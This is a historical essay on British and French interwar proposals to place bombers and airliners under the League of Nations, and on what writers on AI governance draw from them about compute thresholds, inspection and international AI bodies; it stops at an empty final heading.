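# The interwar plans to internationalize aviation as a precedent for governing AI

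## What the interwar plans for aviation proposed

Between the two world wars, politicians and campaigners, above all in Britain and France, proposed transferring bombers and large airliners from national governments to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up in 1920 to keep the peace. The plans failed, but writers on artificial intelligence have returned to them because they were an early attempt to put a fast-moving technology, useful in peace and in war, under an international body while rival states competed in it. For example, *Silicon Sovereigns*, an essay by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025), reviews the main history of the plans, Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, alongside recent books on AI.

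In the interwar period, "international control" meant placing a technology under binding international regulation, inspection or ownership. Internationalization was its strongest form, in which an international body would own or operate the machines.

### The fear of the knock-out blow

The plans grew out of the theory that the next war would open with a "knock-out blow" from the air. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) traces the theory's popularity to Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, formerly Britain's representative on aviation questions at Geneva, the League's seat, who set it out in *The Times* in March 1922. After the stalemate of the Western Front, Groves and writers like him thought bombing civilians would bring victory faster than fighting between armies. Thousands of aircraft would strike the enemy's arsenals, dockyards and great cities at the very start, breaking the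 population's morale and forcing its government to surrender within days or weeks. Deaths might run into the millions, and diplomacy looked far too slow to prevent the attack.

Groves and other writers, most of them conservative, concluded that Britain needed an air force as large as the biggest one within striking distance. Much of the left preferred disarmament. A third proposal, internationalization, drew support from both camps.

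Stanley Baldwin gave the theory its most famous expression on 10 November 1932, when the House of Commons debated a Labour motion on disarmament. Baldwin, a former prime minister, led the Conservative Party and sat in the coalition cabinet. "The bomber will always get through", he warned, according to Hansard (1932), the official record of Parliament. He reasoned that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a single city would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud, for a few aircraft. The only defense left, he said, was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

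Baldwin then dismissed the remedies under discussion at Geneva. He argued that if states agreed to build smaller aircraft, scientists would build smaller and stronger bombs. A ban on bombing would not survive a war, he said, because a man with his back to the wall uses whatever weapon he has. He favored abolishing air forces altogether "if it were possible", but pointed out that civil aviation would remain, and with it the "potential bombers".

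Holman observes that this part of a well-known speech is little known. Baldwin's support was heavily hedged. He complained that nobody quite knew what "international control" meant and that "the subject has never been investigated", although the French delegation at Geneva had circulated a detailed study seven months earlier. He asked the countries with air forces, together with Germany, to investigate the subject. A week after the speech, the British government proposed examining whether effective control of civil aviation was practicable. The following March, Baldwin told the Commons that such control must not hamper the fullest development of aviation (Hansard, 1933).

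### Two proposals that leaned on each other

Advocates usually called for both an international air force and the internationalization of civil aviation. The air force, also called an air police, would deter or punish aggression on the League's behalf. A League body would own or run the airlines.

If states had abolished their air forces but kept their airlines, a state with a big airline could have turned its airliners into makeshift bombers, and its disarmed neighbors would have had nothing to stop them with. Britain would have been among the vulnerable states, since Groves had pointed out in 1922 that its airlines were few and weak beside those of the Continent. If the League had owned the airlines but had no fighting force, a government bent on war might have seized the aircraft on its airfields. The League's air force was meant to guard against that.

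Jonathan Griffin, a journalist who campaigned for international control, treated the two proposals as partial substitutes. In his view, the more thoroughly states internationalized civil aviation, the less they would need a League air force, and vice versa. Holman finds that most advocates preferred to have both.

### From earmarked squadrons to a League air force

Some schemes required much more of states than others. Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative politician who had helped create the League, made one of the most modest proposals in 1922. Members would guarantee one another's defense, and each would earmark some of its own aircraft "to be ready to crush anyone who ventured on a sudden air attack". Each state would still own and command its squadrons, but it would give up the freedom to stay out of joint military action, which the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, had left to its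 discretion. Groves, who was not enthusiastic about disarmament, called this the most promising suggestion any League member had yet made.

Philip Noel Baker, then a professor of international relations in London, went a step further in 1927. His scheme also relied on contingents from national air forces, so governments would have kept ownership and, by implication, command. But he added "skeleton bases and depôts" for foreign air units coming to help a threatened country. States would have had to accept standing facilities for other countries' squadrons on their soil, which would have brought the League closer to having its own airfields and staff.

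By the end of the decade the idea had reached people well outside the peace movement. In the 1929 volume of his history of the First World War, Winston Churchill wrote that the drafters of the Covenant might have missed a chance to declare that "the power of the air should be reserved to the League of Nations". Taken literally, this was far more radical than Cecil's proposal, because it would have left states with no air power.

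David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal member of Parliament, became the most persistent British advocate of an international police force. His book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930) was the standard work on the subject, and Holman draws five principles from it:

1. The force must be stronger in numbers and weapons than any possible enemy, including states outside the League such as the United States and the Soviet Union.
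2. It may not intervene in the domestic affairs of League members.
3. It protects only the states that contribute to it, so that nobody can enjoy its protection for free.
4. It has a single command, which the League exercises.
5. It includes land, sea and air forces, so that one country does not surrender a large navy while another keeps a large army.

Command would pass from governments to the League. The five principles do not settle who would own the aircraft. States would also lose any hope of outgunning the League. That is a great deal to ask, but Davies replied that the Covenant had already taken away their right to go to war except under certain conditions. In 1930 he thought that aircraft were not yet ready to do the work alone. In 1934 he wrote that a nation with mastery of the air could annihilate an enemy country's whole population, and the New Commonwealth, the society he founded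 in 1932, published almost entirely on the air force.

*Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes what the most ambitious plans had in common. States would surrender their bombers and large airliners to the League and keep only light aircraft, and the League would run its own air force and airline. The psychologist William McDougall had outlined the military part in 1927. He argued that once national air forces had disbanded, a small international force at a few well-chosen centers could enforce the rulings of an international court, because resistance to the only air force in existence would be hopeless.

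Noel Baker set out a detailed plan for such a force in 1934. The League would recruit, equip and pay a single corps that owed allegiance to the League alone. Its chief of staff would come from a small country, perhaps Sweden or the Netherlands, because no great power would trust an officer from a rival. Its bases would also be in smaller countries, where no powerful government could seize the aircraft. Noel Baker estimated that a thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe at first and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces.

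Noel Baker's corps would fly fighters but no bombers. He shared the general disbelief in air defense, but he thought fighters could work once national air forces were gone. The only opponents left would be converted airliners, and purpose-built fighters could shoot those down or wreck their airfields. If the raids continued, he expected the League to mobilize other countries' civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities until it stopped, so even the mildest version of the air police kept the knock-out blow as a last resort.

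For the civil half, a committee with Griffin as its secretary designed a corporation called World Airways. It would own every aircraft and airfield, present and future, and the transport ministers of the participating states would direct it. No country could supply more than a tenth of the corporation's staff. World Airways would sell shares to the public through post offices and could not insure its property against war. The committee hoped these two measures would give ordinary people a financial interest in preventing wars, even distant ones. If war broke out, a two-thirds majority of the participating states, not counting the belligerents, could order the fleet into action against the aggressor.

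The advocates never agreed on what an air police should be allowed to do. Some followed Noel Baker in limiting it to interception. Others wanted a force that could strike back, and L.E.O. Charlton, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force (RAF), was willing to let it bomb cities. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, so Charlton asked for a force one third stronger than the largest national air force, or about 3,000 aircraft. Noel Baker's low figure had depended on every country disarming, but with two great powers outside the scheme, the League would have had to win an arms race.

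Pacifists thought the scheme a contradiction. Helena Swanwick, who had led the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argued that a knock-out blow would come without warning, so an international force could do little except devastate the aggressor's country afterwards. She also argued that a government expecting the League to rule against it might attack first. Noel Baker's design partly answers her first objection, since his fighters would already be stationed across Europe and watching for conversions, but it answers the second less well.

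### The French plan at Geneva

These schemes came from private individuals and from politicians speaking for themselves. The idea became a matter of diplomacy at the League's Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. On 5 February André Tardieu presented a French plan that The Spectator (1932) called "generally unexpected". The plan's text, in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), sorts aircraft by unladen weight and leaves the limits blank for the Conference to fill in.

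The League would own the heaviest military aircraft, decide where to station them, and organize the command of an international air force. States could own medium-weight bombers only if they promised to make them available to the League for common action against an aggressor, and these aircraft would be under permanent League inspection. Governments could use their lightest military aircraft freely. Only international organizations under the League could build and use large civil aircraft, and the League could requisition the whole fleet. France called this arrangement for civil aviation the necessary condition of everything else in the plan.

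The French government asked for somewhat less than the boldest campaigners. Under its plan, a state bombed from the air in breach of the rules could immediately use all its aircraft, including those it had promised to the League, and only had to notify Geneva. France also attached heavy political conditions, including compulsory arbitration and an agreed definition of the aggressor, and no obligation would take effect until every contracting party had ratified. Yet France gave the Conference a stark choice between a League with executive authority and a League "paralysed by the uncompromising attitude of national sovereignty". Six days later, Spain asked in one line for the complete abolition of military aviation and the internationalization of civil aviation.

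The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), the April study that Baldwin overlooked, set out how an internationalized airline would work. Only bodies called International Air Transport Unions would be allowed to own large transport aircraft. Each would have an assembly of all its member states, a council to plan routes, and a managing committee. The Unions would license international companies to fly the routes, with pilots drawn from the member countries in fair proportion, and would divide orders for new aircraft among national industries. States would keep their airfields. The delegation maintained that none of this touched "the essential sovereign rights of States", which is hard to reconcile with what it had said about sovereignty in February.

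In November 1932 France proposed another plan, mainly for Europe. The League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932) would abolish national bombers and create a European Air Transport Union to manage public air transport. It also revives the suggestion of a permanent League air force, staffed by volunteers from different countries under a quota and equipped with the bombers that national air forces would give up. The Conference adopted none of these schemes.

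### Why the idea appealed

Holman attributes the enthusiasm to two outcomes of the First World War that happened to coincide. The theory of the knock-out blow made international control of aviation seem necessary, and liberal internationalism, the belief that law and common institutions could prevent war, made it seem possible. The enthusiasm depended on both, which accounts well for its timing. Fear of bombers was no weaker in 1938 than in 1932, but the League had failed in crisis after crisis, and cooperation with the dictatorships had become hopeless. By then, even Charlton was calling for faster national rearmament.

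In a chapter of his book, *The Shape of Things to Come*, Zaidi (2021) argues that the proposals reflected fear, but also a national enthusiasm for aviation and Britain's own strength in the air. He calls the outlook behind them technological internationalism, the belief that powerful machines, run by international organizations and their experts, could secure peace. Its adherents did not want to ban the aeroplane, because they thought that nobody could stop its spread and that, under international control, it would bind nations together through trade and travel and give the League a weapon. Zaidi finds the same outlook after August 1945, when internationalists turned from aviation to atomic energy.

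That outlook had a military side, which Zaidi connects with the liberal hope that scientific weapons could replace mass armies and save lives. Calling the force a "police" let its supporters present bombing as law enforcement rather than war. Zaidi (2021), in *Controlling Scientific War*, notes that aircraft had apparently controlled vast imperial territories cheaply and effectively. Internationalists of the 1920s took this as a model and concluded that only aviation could give the League the power to enforce its decisions.

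The designs support Zaidi on this. Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, suggested in 1934 that an international air force might keep order "in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation", as the RAF was doing in Iraq. McDougall wanted his force to protect civilization from "barbaric hordes". Neither task was related to defending London against a knock-out blow. Noel Baker's proposed force of a thousand fighters, which would have been forbidden to bomb and at first confined to Europe, fits Holman's account better.

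## How Zaidi and writers linked to GovAI bring aviation into the AI debate

Zaidi's book follows these plans, and the later ones for atomic energy, up to 1950. As Chesterman points out in his review, the term AI appears only once, on the last page. Zaidi makes no recommendation there, but observes that AI, like aviation and atomic energy before it, raises the prospect of economic growth, arms races "and possibly the extinction of the human race".

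Zaidi is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that in 2021 was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and is now a separate non-profit. According to his GovAI profile page (*Waqar Zaidi*), his current project concerns civil aviation, the Cold War and development in West Asia after 1945. The page lists no work on AI, and he does not appear to have published on the subject since 2021.

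That year he and Allan Dafoe, then also at GovAI, wrote the working paper *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), which looks for lessons for AI and other powerful technologies in the attempts to control atomic energy from 1944 to 1951. They mention aviation only briefly. They list it among the technologies for which states created or contemplated international regimes, and their conclusion includes the Geneva talks of 1932 among the episodes that deserve study. They also note how rarely great powers have seriously discussed avoiding an arms race in a new technology, and add in a footnote that efforts to control aviation may be the "next best analogy". They are therefore comparing diplomatic efforts, and do not claim that aeroplanes resemble AI.

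Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist who has also worked with GovAI, likewise puts the plans in a footnote. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), Trager argues that attempts to control the peacetime spread of dangerous technologies began with nuclear weapons in 1945. The footnote lists earlier exceptions, including the proposals to internationalize airpower. It names Churchill as an advocate and cites Zaidi's book. Trager calls the airpower proposals one of the few broad-based calls to limit a technology's spread because people thought it "dangerous in itself".

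That description fits the military half of the plans better than the civil half, because the internationalists mostly welcomed the spread of flying but objected to national ownership of aircraft.

Trager also quotes Baldwin's line about the bomber in the main text, but wrongly identifies him as prime minister in 1932. Trager uses the line to support a prediction that autonomous weapons will favor attackers over defenders when civilians are the target. Here Trager uses the interwar years as evidence about a weapon, and the argument does not involve the League.

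Chesterman, who is not a GovAI author, makes the most direct connection between the 1930s and the present. He thinks technological internationalism survives, "at least among a certain class of intellectuals", in proposals to give global experts some role in governing AI. He traces the idea's origin without implying that it would work, and notes that the efforts to internationalize aviation and atomic energy both failed. The academics, technology executives and UN secretary-general he cites as continuing this outlook compare AI with atomic energy. The commentators described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also found that the obvious comparison.

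### The lessons of the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe draw their lessons from atomic energy, so those lessons have to be tested separately on aviation. The atomic case is the Baruch Plan, the US proposal of June 1946 to put atomic energy under a United Nations authority. The plan adapted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a State Department study that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all mining, refining and production of fissionable material, and would supply, license and inspect national power plants. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the last stage. The Soviet Union replied with a plan that required early American disarmament, and the talks had failed by the end of 1946.

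Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons:

1. Proposals that would normally look naive or extreme can win serious discussion and even become official policy.
2. People support or oppose control for different reasons, and they change their minds. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, revised his terms for cooperating with Moscow several times between December 1944 and September 1945.
3. Realists, meaning policymakers who put power and national interest first, may support control, and their support may be crucial.
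4. Secrecy and security will be central. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, used his control of information to convince President Truman that the US monopoly would last. He usually predicted twenty years; it lasted four.
5. Public opinion matters, though it can be incoherent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.
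6. Technical experts can shape policy, but opponents may dismiss them as politically naive.
7. Governments muddle through, and domestic politics pulls them about. Truman chose Bernard Baruch as negotiator largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it.
8. A workable scheme is hard to agree on. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to Moscow's survival.
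9. Attempts to cooperate carry strategic, diplomatic, political and technological risks.

They add that even preventive war can find supporters. Several American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe do not test these lessons on the interwar plans, but the record allows some inferences. They say that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of rupture in world politics both help a radical proposal. The theory of the knock-out blow met the first condition. France, a great power, also took up internationalization.

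The second condition fits less well, because the French plan came more than thirteen years after the armistice. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on governing AI in a divided world, observes that the League would not have existed without the First World War, nor the United Nations without the Second. In aviation, the war had produced the institution and the habit of conferring, but the radical plan came in peacetime.

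The lesson about realists also applies to aviation. In 1946 some realists backed international control of atomic energy to please the public, some to keep atomic policy inside their own department, and some because they thought the American plan protected American security. They hoped Moscow would be blamed if the talks failed, and they quickly lost interest. Baldwin's hedged support in November 1932, followed within months by his warning that control must not hamper civil aviation, looks similar, although his motives are unclear from his speeches.

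Zaidi's own research offers firmer evidence. Chesterman reports from Zaidi's book that many early schemes for a global force really assumed particular countries' armed services, notably the proposer's own, flying under an international flag. *The Economist* was wary of French ambitions in the 1930s, yet it found the case for internationalization "overwhelming". A realist could support a League air force that his own country would supply, but he would have had much less reason to accept Noel Baker's version, which kept command and bases away from the great powers.

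### Was aviation closer to AI than the bomb was?

Zaidi and Dafoe also list the ways in which nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI, but they do not apply the list to aviation. A comparison inferred from the interwar plans suggests that the aeroplane was closer to AI than nuclear technology was in ownership and economic value, but probably no closer in verification.

Zaidi and the writers linked to GovAI begin with the private sector, which develops most AI and will probably continue whatever governments do, whereas states funded and controlled early nuclear technology. Chesterman notes that by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's AI index. The interwar planners faced a similar problem, because airlines and aircraft makers already existed. World Airways would have absorbed the airlines, while the French scheme kept a role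 for companies and manufacturers. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not have to deal with a comparable civil industry. Chesterman argues that bodies like the United Nations are ill-suited to direct participation by private firms and often oppose it. The French scheme did make room for private firms, but it was never tested.

AI is also already a major economic technology worldwide, while in the 1940s the economic value of atomic energy was unclear and only a few places had it. Aviation was somewhere in between. Controlling it would have interfered with a working industry, as Baldwin feared, but AI has spread much further than aviation had. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that billions of people use AI every day, and conclude that an international body would have to limit itself to the most advanced and dangerous systems. The French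 drafters made a comparable choice when they exempted light aircraft.

Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear activity is easier to detect than AI activity, and the nuclear supply chain easier to control. Aircraft were also easier to verify than AI, because inspectors could count and weigh them, and the French plan depended on their doing so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Tests of what AI can do are also imprecise.

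The contrast is weaker if inspectors count the hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training the largest models takes huge, visible data centers and chips from a very concentrated industry. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield would therefore base regulation on the computing power used to train a model, since regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it.

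The French plan used unladen weight as Belfield uses compute, as a measurable substitute for a danger that is hard to measure directly. Baldwin thought scientists would get around any limit on size. The same objection applies to compute, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for his scheme.

Zaidi and Dafoe also worry that the dangers of AI can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic, and that no visible disaster may come before the attempt to govern it. In this respect, the internationalists of 1932 are a better precedent than the negotiators of 1946, who met after Hiroshima, because a forecast was enough to bring a French plan to Geneva in 1932. But far more people could picture a bomber over London than can picture an AI system escaping its developers' control.

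Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. Air power, as its theorists understood it, had no plateau either, which is why Charlton called for a League force larger than any rival's. Aviation offers little guidance on accidents, another difference they list. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race for advanced AI: a rival may win it, it may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology. They call the first two familiar from past arms races and the third new, and nobody in the 1930s feared that aircraft would act on their own.

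### Matching the proposed AI institutions to aviation designs

Proposals for international AI bodies differ mainly in what the body would do. An early typology by Ho and colleagues, who include Dafoe and Trager, describes four types: a commission to build scientific consensus; a governance organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance; a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to develop or acquire advanced systems and give countries access to them; and a joint project for safety research. Their precedents for the governance organization include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs. They cite CERN, the European particle physics centre, as a precedent for the safety project.

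The current debate also includes a more drastic option, which is to have a single international developer and ban any rivals. The table's matches with aviation are inferences.

| Body for AI | Function | Nearest aviation design | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Agrees safety rules and helps states apply them | ICAO | ICAO came after the interwar plans and leaves aircraft in national and private hands |
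| Inspection body ("IAEA for AI") | Sets rules and checks compliance | Permanent League inspection of medium bombers, in the French plan of February 1932 | States also had to promise those bombers to the League |
| Joint laboratory ("CERN for AI") | Pools researchers and computing power | None close; the French Air Transport Unions shared management and staff | The Unions would have run air services, and nobody else could have owned large transport aircraft |
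| Sole international developer | Builds the most advanced systems while others may not | World Airways, and McDougall's single air force | These were monopolies on owning and flying aircraft more than on inventing them |

A CERN for AI would be an international monopoly only if its founders also barred rival projects. CERN cannot stop a government from building its own accelerator, and Ho and colleagues imagine their safety project working in parallel with industry. A few willing countries could start such a laboratory, whereas the League air force needed far more agreement because Noel Baker's version depended on every state disarming.

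*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the exclusive version in discussing when states could safely relax a treaty restricting the most capable AI systems. One option, which it takes from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, is to create a single global development project and keep everyone outside it under the original restrictions. The paper warns that this would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and that the project could become powerful compared with any one signatory, which is what Davies had wanted for his international police.

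Belfield proposes a US-led AI project with allies and companies, something between a laboratory and a monopoly. It would gradually absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries last. The closest aviation parallel is the force Charlton proposed in 1937, which would have had to outbuild the great powers that stayed outside it.

Recent writers on the milder options often borrow from several institutions at once. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites ICAO and its maritime counterpart as systems that combine common standards, risk-based oversight, incident investigation and audits. ICAO is an aviation precedent, but for regulating a technology that stays in national hands. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) finds that the IAEA remains a frequent model. Most of the analyses she covers also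 stress its limits, and many advise against copying just one existing institution.

### Arguing from one failed episode

An obvious objection is that one failure proves little, and Zaidi and Dafoe raise it against their own study. The atomic negotiations are a single observation (n=1), and one large shock could have changed the result. They reply that the outcome should not be the main evidence, because historians can also study how decision-makers took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies, and each of these is informative whatever the outcome.

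The reply also applies to aviation. Baldwin overlooked the French study, which shows that a senior minister can miss a detailed proposal already under consideration. That would be useful to know even if the Conference had succeeded.

Even with aviation added, the historical evidence is limited. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they depend on what historians have chosen to study, which for their case is mostly the American side. The best work on the aviation plans likewise focuses mostly on Britain. The two cases are also not independent, since by Zaidi's own account internationalists carried the same outlook from aviation to atomic energy after August 1945. And because both efforts failed, comparing them cannot show what success would have required.

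Other critics doubt that much can be learned about one technology from another so different. Hatz lists their reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes fast. She adds that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can study it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that expert groups may gradually build norms that later support institutions, as some accounts of arms control suggest, but that the world may not be able to wait for them.

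Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison with nuclear weapons, because much of its usefulness does not depend on the two technologies being closely similar. Researchers can draw on it for concepts to describe strategic rivalry, for warnings about what is unlikely to work, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This suggests that aviation is most useful for the last purpose, because a government did propose handing its heaviest bombers to an international body, which shows that such an idea can reach a diplomatic conference. Using the plans as a warning requires an explanation of why they failed, and Zaidi and Dafoe's nine lessons explain a different failure.

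## Civil technology that can be turned to war

Campaigners and diplomats wanted to control airliners mainly because they wanted to get rid of bombers. If every state scrapped its bombers but kept its airlines, the state with the largest civil fleet could rearm fastest, since it would already have the aircraft, pilots and factories. A government that expected this would refuse to give up its bombers, so military disarmament seemed to require controlling civil aviation as well.

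Germany illustrated the problem because the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it an air force but allowed it airlines. In the League of Nations' 1930 *Enquiries* into international air navigation, the aviation editor Henri Bouché calculated that German aircraft flew 9.6 million kilometers on regular routes in 1929, slightly farther than French aircraft and over four times as far as British ones. Distance is only a rough guide to fleet size, but these figures suggest that if Britain had also given up its air force, Germany would have been much stronger in the air.

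In its April 1932 memorandum to the League of Nations, the French delegation at Geneva argued that air forces had to go on expanding to keep up with civil aviation. On that view, a limit on bombers could not last while airlines grew freely.

The Disarmament Conference accepted the link between civil and military aviation in a resolution of 23 July 1932. The Spanish delegate, de Madariaga, summarized its terms in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932). States would abolish bombing from the air only if they could agree on measures to make the ban effective. These had to include limits on military aircraft, regulation of civil aircraft, and an "international regime" for civil aircraft that exceeded the limits.

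### How easily an airliner became a bomber

All of this depended on convertibility, or how easily a civil aircraft could be turned into a bomber, and experts disagreed about it. P.R.C. Groves, who had popularized the theory of the knock-out blow, reviewed the dispute in a memorandum for the League of Nations volume of 1930. Between 1919 and 1922, committees of air experts in Paris, Geneva and Washington had each concluded that civil aircraft were easy to convert, and that any measure to prevent conversion would also hold back civil aviation. But a committee of civil aviation experts that met in Brussels in 1927 thought civil and military aircraft could be made to grow more different. If designers concentrated on economy, it expected airliners to become "less and less useful for military purposes".

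Groves thought that small civil aircraft could not be converted into modern fighters, which often had 500-horsepower engines, while a light aeroplane had 40 to 100 horsepower. Airliners were easier to turn into bombers, because airlines and air forces both wanted range, reliability, speed and carrying capacity. He estimated that the de Havilland Hercules, which flew the route from Cairo to Karachi, could carry two-thirds of a ton of bombs to a target 500 miles away.

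Skeptics replied that airliners could not fly high enough and were hard to defend with guns. Groves answered that neither defect mattered much at night. Frederick Guest, a former British air minister, told Parliament in 1928 that airliners could become bombers "within a week". A member of the British Air Staff had said that airliners would be useful at night or in poor visibility after "comparatively minor modifications".

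The dispute continued after the Disarmament Conference. In a 1938 report, the British government concluded that "the military aspect of aviation cannot fundamentally be separated from the civil aspect". The American Historical Association's pamphlet *How Free Are the Skyways?* (1945) quotes this conclusion but adds that most civil aircraft were not easy to convert to combat. It describes the stronger connection as one of people and industry, because airlines gave crews practice in long-distance flying, let them map possible targets abroad, and supported factories that could switch to making bombers in a war.

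Much of the disagreement about how dangerous airliners were came from comparing them with different things. A converted airliner was a poor weapon compared with the heavy bombers of 1945. Groves and the French delegation were thinking of a night raid on a country with few or no military aircraft, where a poor bomber might have been enough. Disarmament would have made airliners more dangerous because it would have left countries with fewer military aircraft. German rearmament is consistent with both views, since the new air force of the mid-1930s used the Junkers Ju 52 airliner as a stopgap bomber and replaced it once purpose-built bombers were ready.

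Not everyone who believed that airliners could be converted into bombers wanted to internationalize aviation. Zaidi shows that British internationalists used this belief to argue for international control of both civil and military flying. Groves instead wanted governments to count airliners as second-class bombers, reduce the number of first-class bombers, and spend more of their air budgets on airlines.

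### Three ways to control civil aircraft

Governments could have limited the design of civil aircraft, inspected and licensed them, or handed them to an international owner.

Limits on aircraft design had to apply to something measurable, such as weight, engine power or speed. National testing offices could have done the measuring, since by 1930 almost every country already required an official certificate of airworthiness before an aircraft could fly. Foreign inspectors could have checked their work. A manufacturer could evade a limit on one quantity by improving another, for instance by putting a stronger engine in a light airframe. In its League of Nations memorandum, the French delegation proposed a limit on unladen weight but acknowledged this problem and said that a limit on engine power might also be needed.

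Inspection and licensing would have left aircraft design unrestricted. Officials would have counted aircraft, engines, pilots and factories, and compared the totals with what the airlines needed for their traffic. A government could have evaded these checks by hiding aircraft or by training military pilots in flying clubs. Even a state that declared its whole fleet could have converted it for war, because inspection gives other countries warning but leaves the aircraft under that state's control.

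International ownership, as in the French plan, was meant to take the fleet out of national control. The drafters still needed a weight limit to decide which aircraft the international body would own, so the difficulties of measurement remained. The body would have supervised its own operating companies, and states would have promised not to requisition the aircraft. But a government could still have seized the aircraft on its airfields, or built up a national fleet of aircraft just under the weight limit.

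The Conference never agreed on numerical limits for aircraft. In July 1932 Britain proposed a strict limit on the unladen weight of military aircraft (Hansard, 1932). By December, eight powers had proposed 1,600 kilograms and Italy 650, according to a parliamentary question recorded in Hansard. Anthony Eden, answering for the Foreign Office, would commit the government only to the lowest figure that others would accept. The French plan had left the limits for civil aircraft blank. The Conference's Air Commission met for the last time in March 1933. Three years later, the British government told Parliament that it saw no chance of progress on supervising civil aviation (Hansard, 1936).

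### The Allied rules for German aircraft

The Allies had already tried numerical limits on Germany. In January 1919 their experts advised that no rule could separate civil from military aircraft. The Supreme Council, the Allied leaders' governing body at the peace conference, rejected the advice. According to Groves, Allied inspectors then spent 1919 and 1920 confiscating aircraft that they called military and the defeated powers called civil. When the Council asked for a definition, the experts repeated that none was possible. The Council insisted, and after months of debate the experts produced the "Nine Rules".

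Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary of state for air, described the rules in a statement that a New Zealand newspaper reported in July 1922 (Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*). The rules barred Germany from building any aircraft that could climb to 4,000 meters, fly at 170 kilometers per hour, or carry more than 600 kilograms, because such aircraft counted as military. The rules also limited fuel and the size of airships, banned pilotless aircraft, and required Germany to register its factories, aircraft and pilots.

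At Bouché's working figure of twelve passengers and their luggage to the ton, 600 kilograms is about seven passengers. Figures that Groves gives for British airliners in service by the end of the decade show how quickly ordinary civil aircraft outgrew the limits:

| Quantity | Limit of 1922 | British airliners by 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 170 km/h | About 177 km/h (Guest's figure for 1928) |
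| Ceiling | 4,000 m | About 5,200 m (de Havilland Hercules) |
| Load | 600 kg | About 1,700 kg (Guest's twenty passengers, at Bouché's rate) |

Some aircraft exceeded the limits from the start. The Staaken E 4/20, a four-engined German airliner completed in 1920, could carry 12 to 18 passengers at more than 200 kilometers per hour. The Allies had it scrapped in November 1922 (Vocke 1981, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*). They also applied the rules retroactively to wartime aircraft that they had released for civil use.

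A small Allied body called the Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee enforced the rules from May 1922. Manufacturers had to send it a description of each new design before they started building, and its inspectors visited the factories. Because it checked designs in advance, the committee did not have to rely on finding finished aircraft, which had been the weakness of the earlier total ban on construction. Under that ban, Vocke writes, firms had left approved aircraft in plain view while hiding newer ones in neighboring buildings, and had moved inspectors' stamps from one airframe to another. By February 1922 Allied inspectors had counted 190 aircraft that German firms had built, or were still building, in violation of the ban.

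Moving abroad was a more effective way around the restrictions. With financial encouragement from the German government, Junkers set up production in Russia and Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach in Denmark. Eynac admitted that German construction in neutral countries was a "delicate point".

German manufacturers also argued that the rules made flying more dangerous. Felix Kasinger, the director of their association, said an aeroplane should be able to cruise on two-thirds of its power and keep the rest for bad weather, so capping its power reduced its margin of safety (Papers Past's *German Aircraft*). Germany could retaliate by refusing to let foreign airlines cross its frontiers, according to the same report.

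The Allies gave up the rules in May 1926. According to Groves, they had come to see the rules as unfair because the same rules would have classed most of their own civil aircraft as military. Under the new agreement (League of Nations, 1926), the Committee of Guarantee withdrew, and Germany promised to keep current lists of its aircraft, engines, factories, pilots and airlines and make them available to the League. Germany also agreed that up to 36 soldiers and sailors who already had licenses could keep flying, and that up to 36 more could learn over six years, privately and at their own expense. If these measures proved inadequate, the German government itself was to correct them.

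Groves believed that the Nine Rules had "certainly prevented" military aviation in Germany while they were in force. He overstated their effect, because German firms went on designing and building aircraft in foreign factories, where the committee had no authority.

### Compute thresholds and aircraft limits

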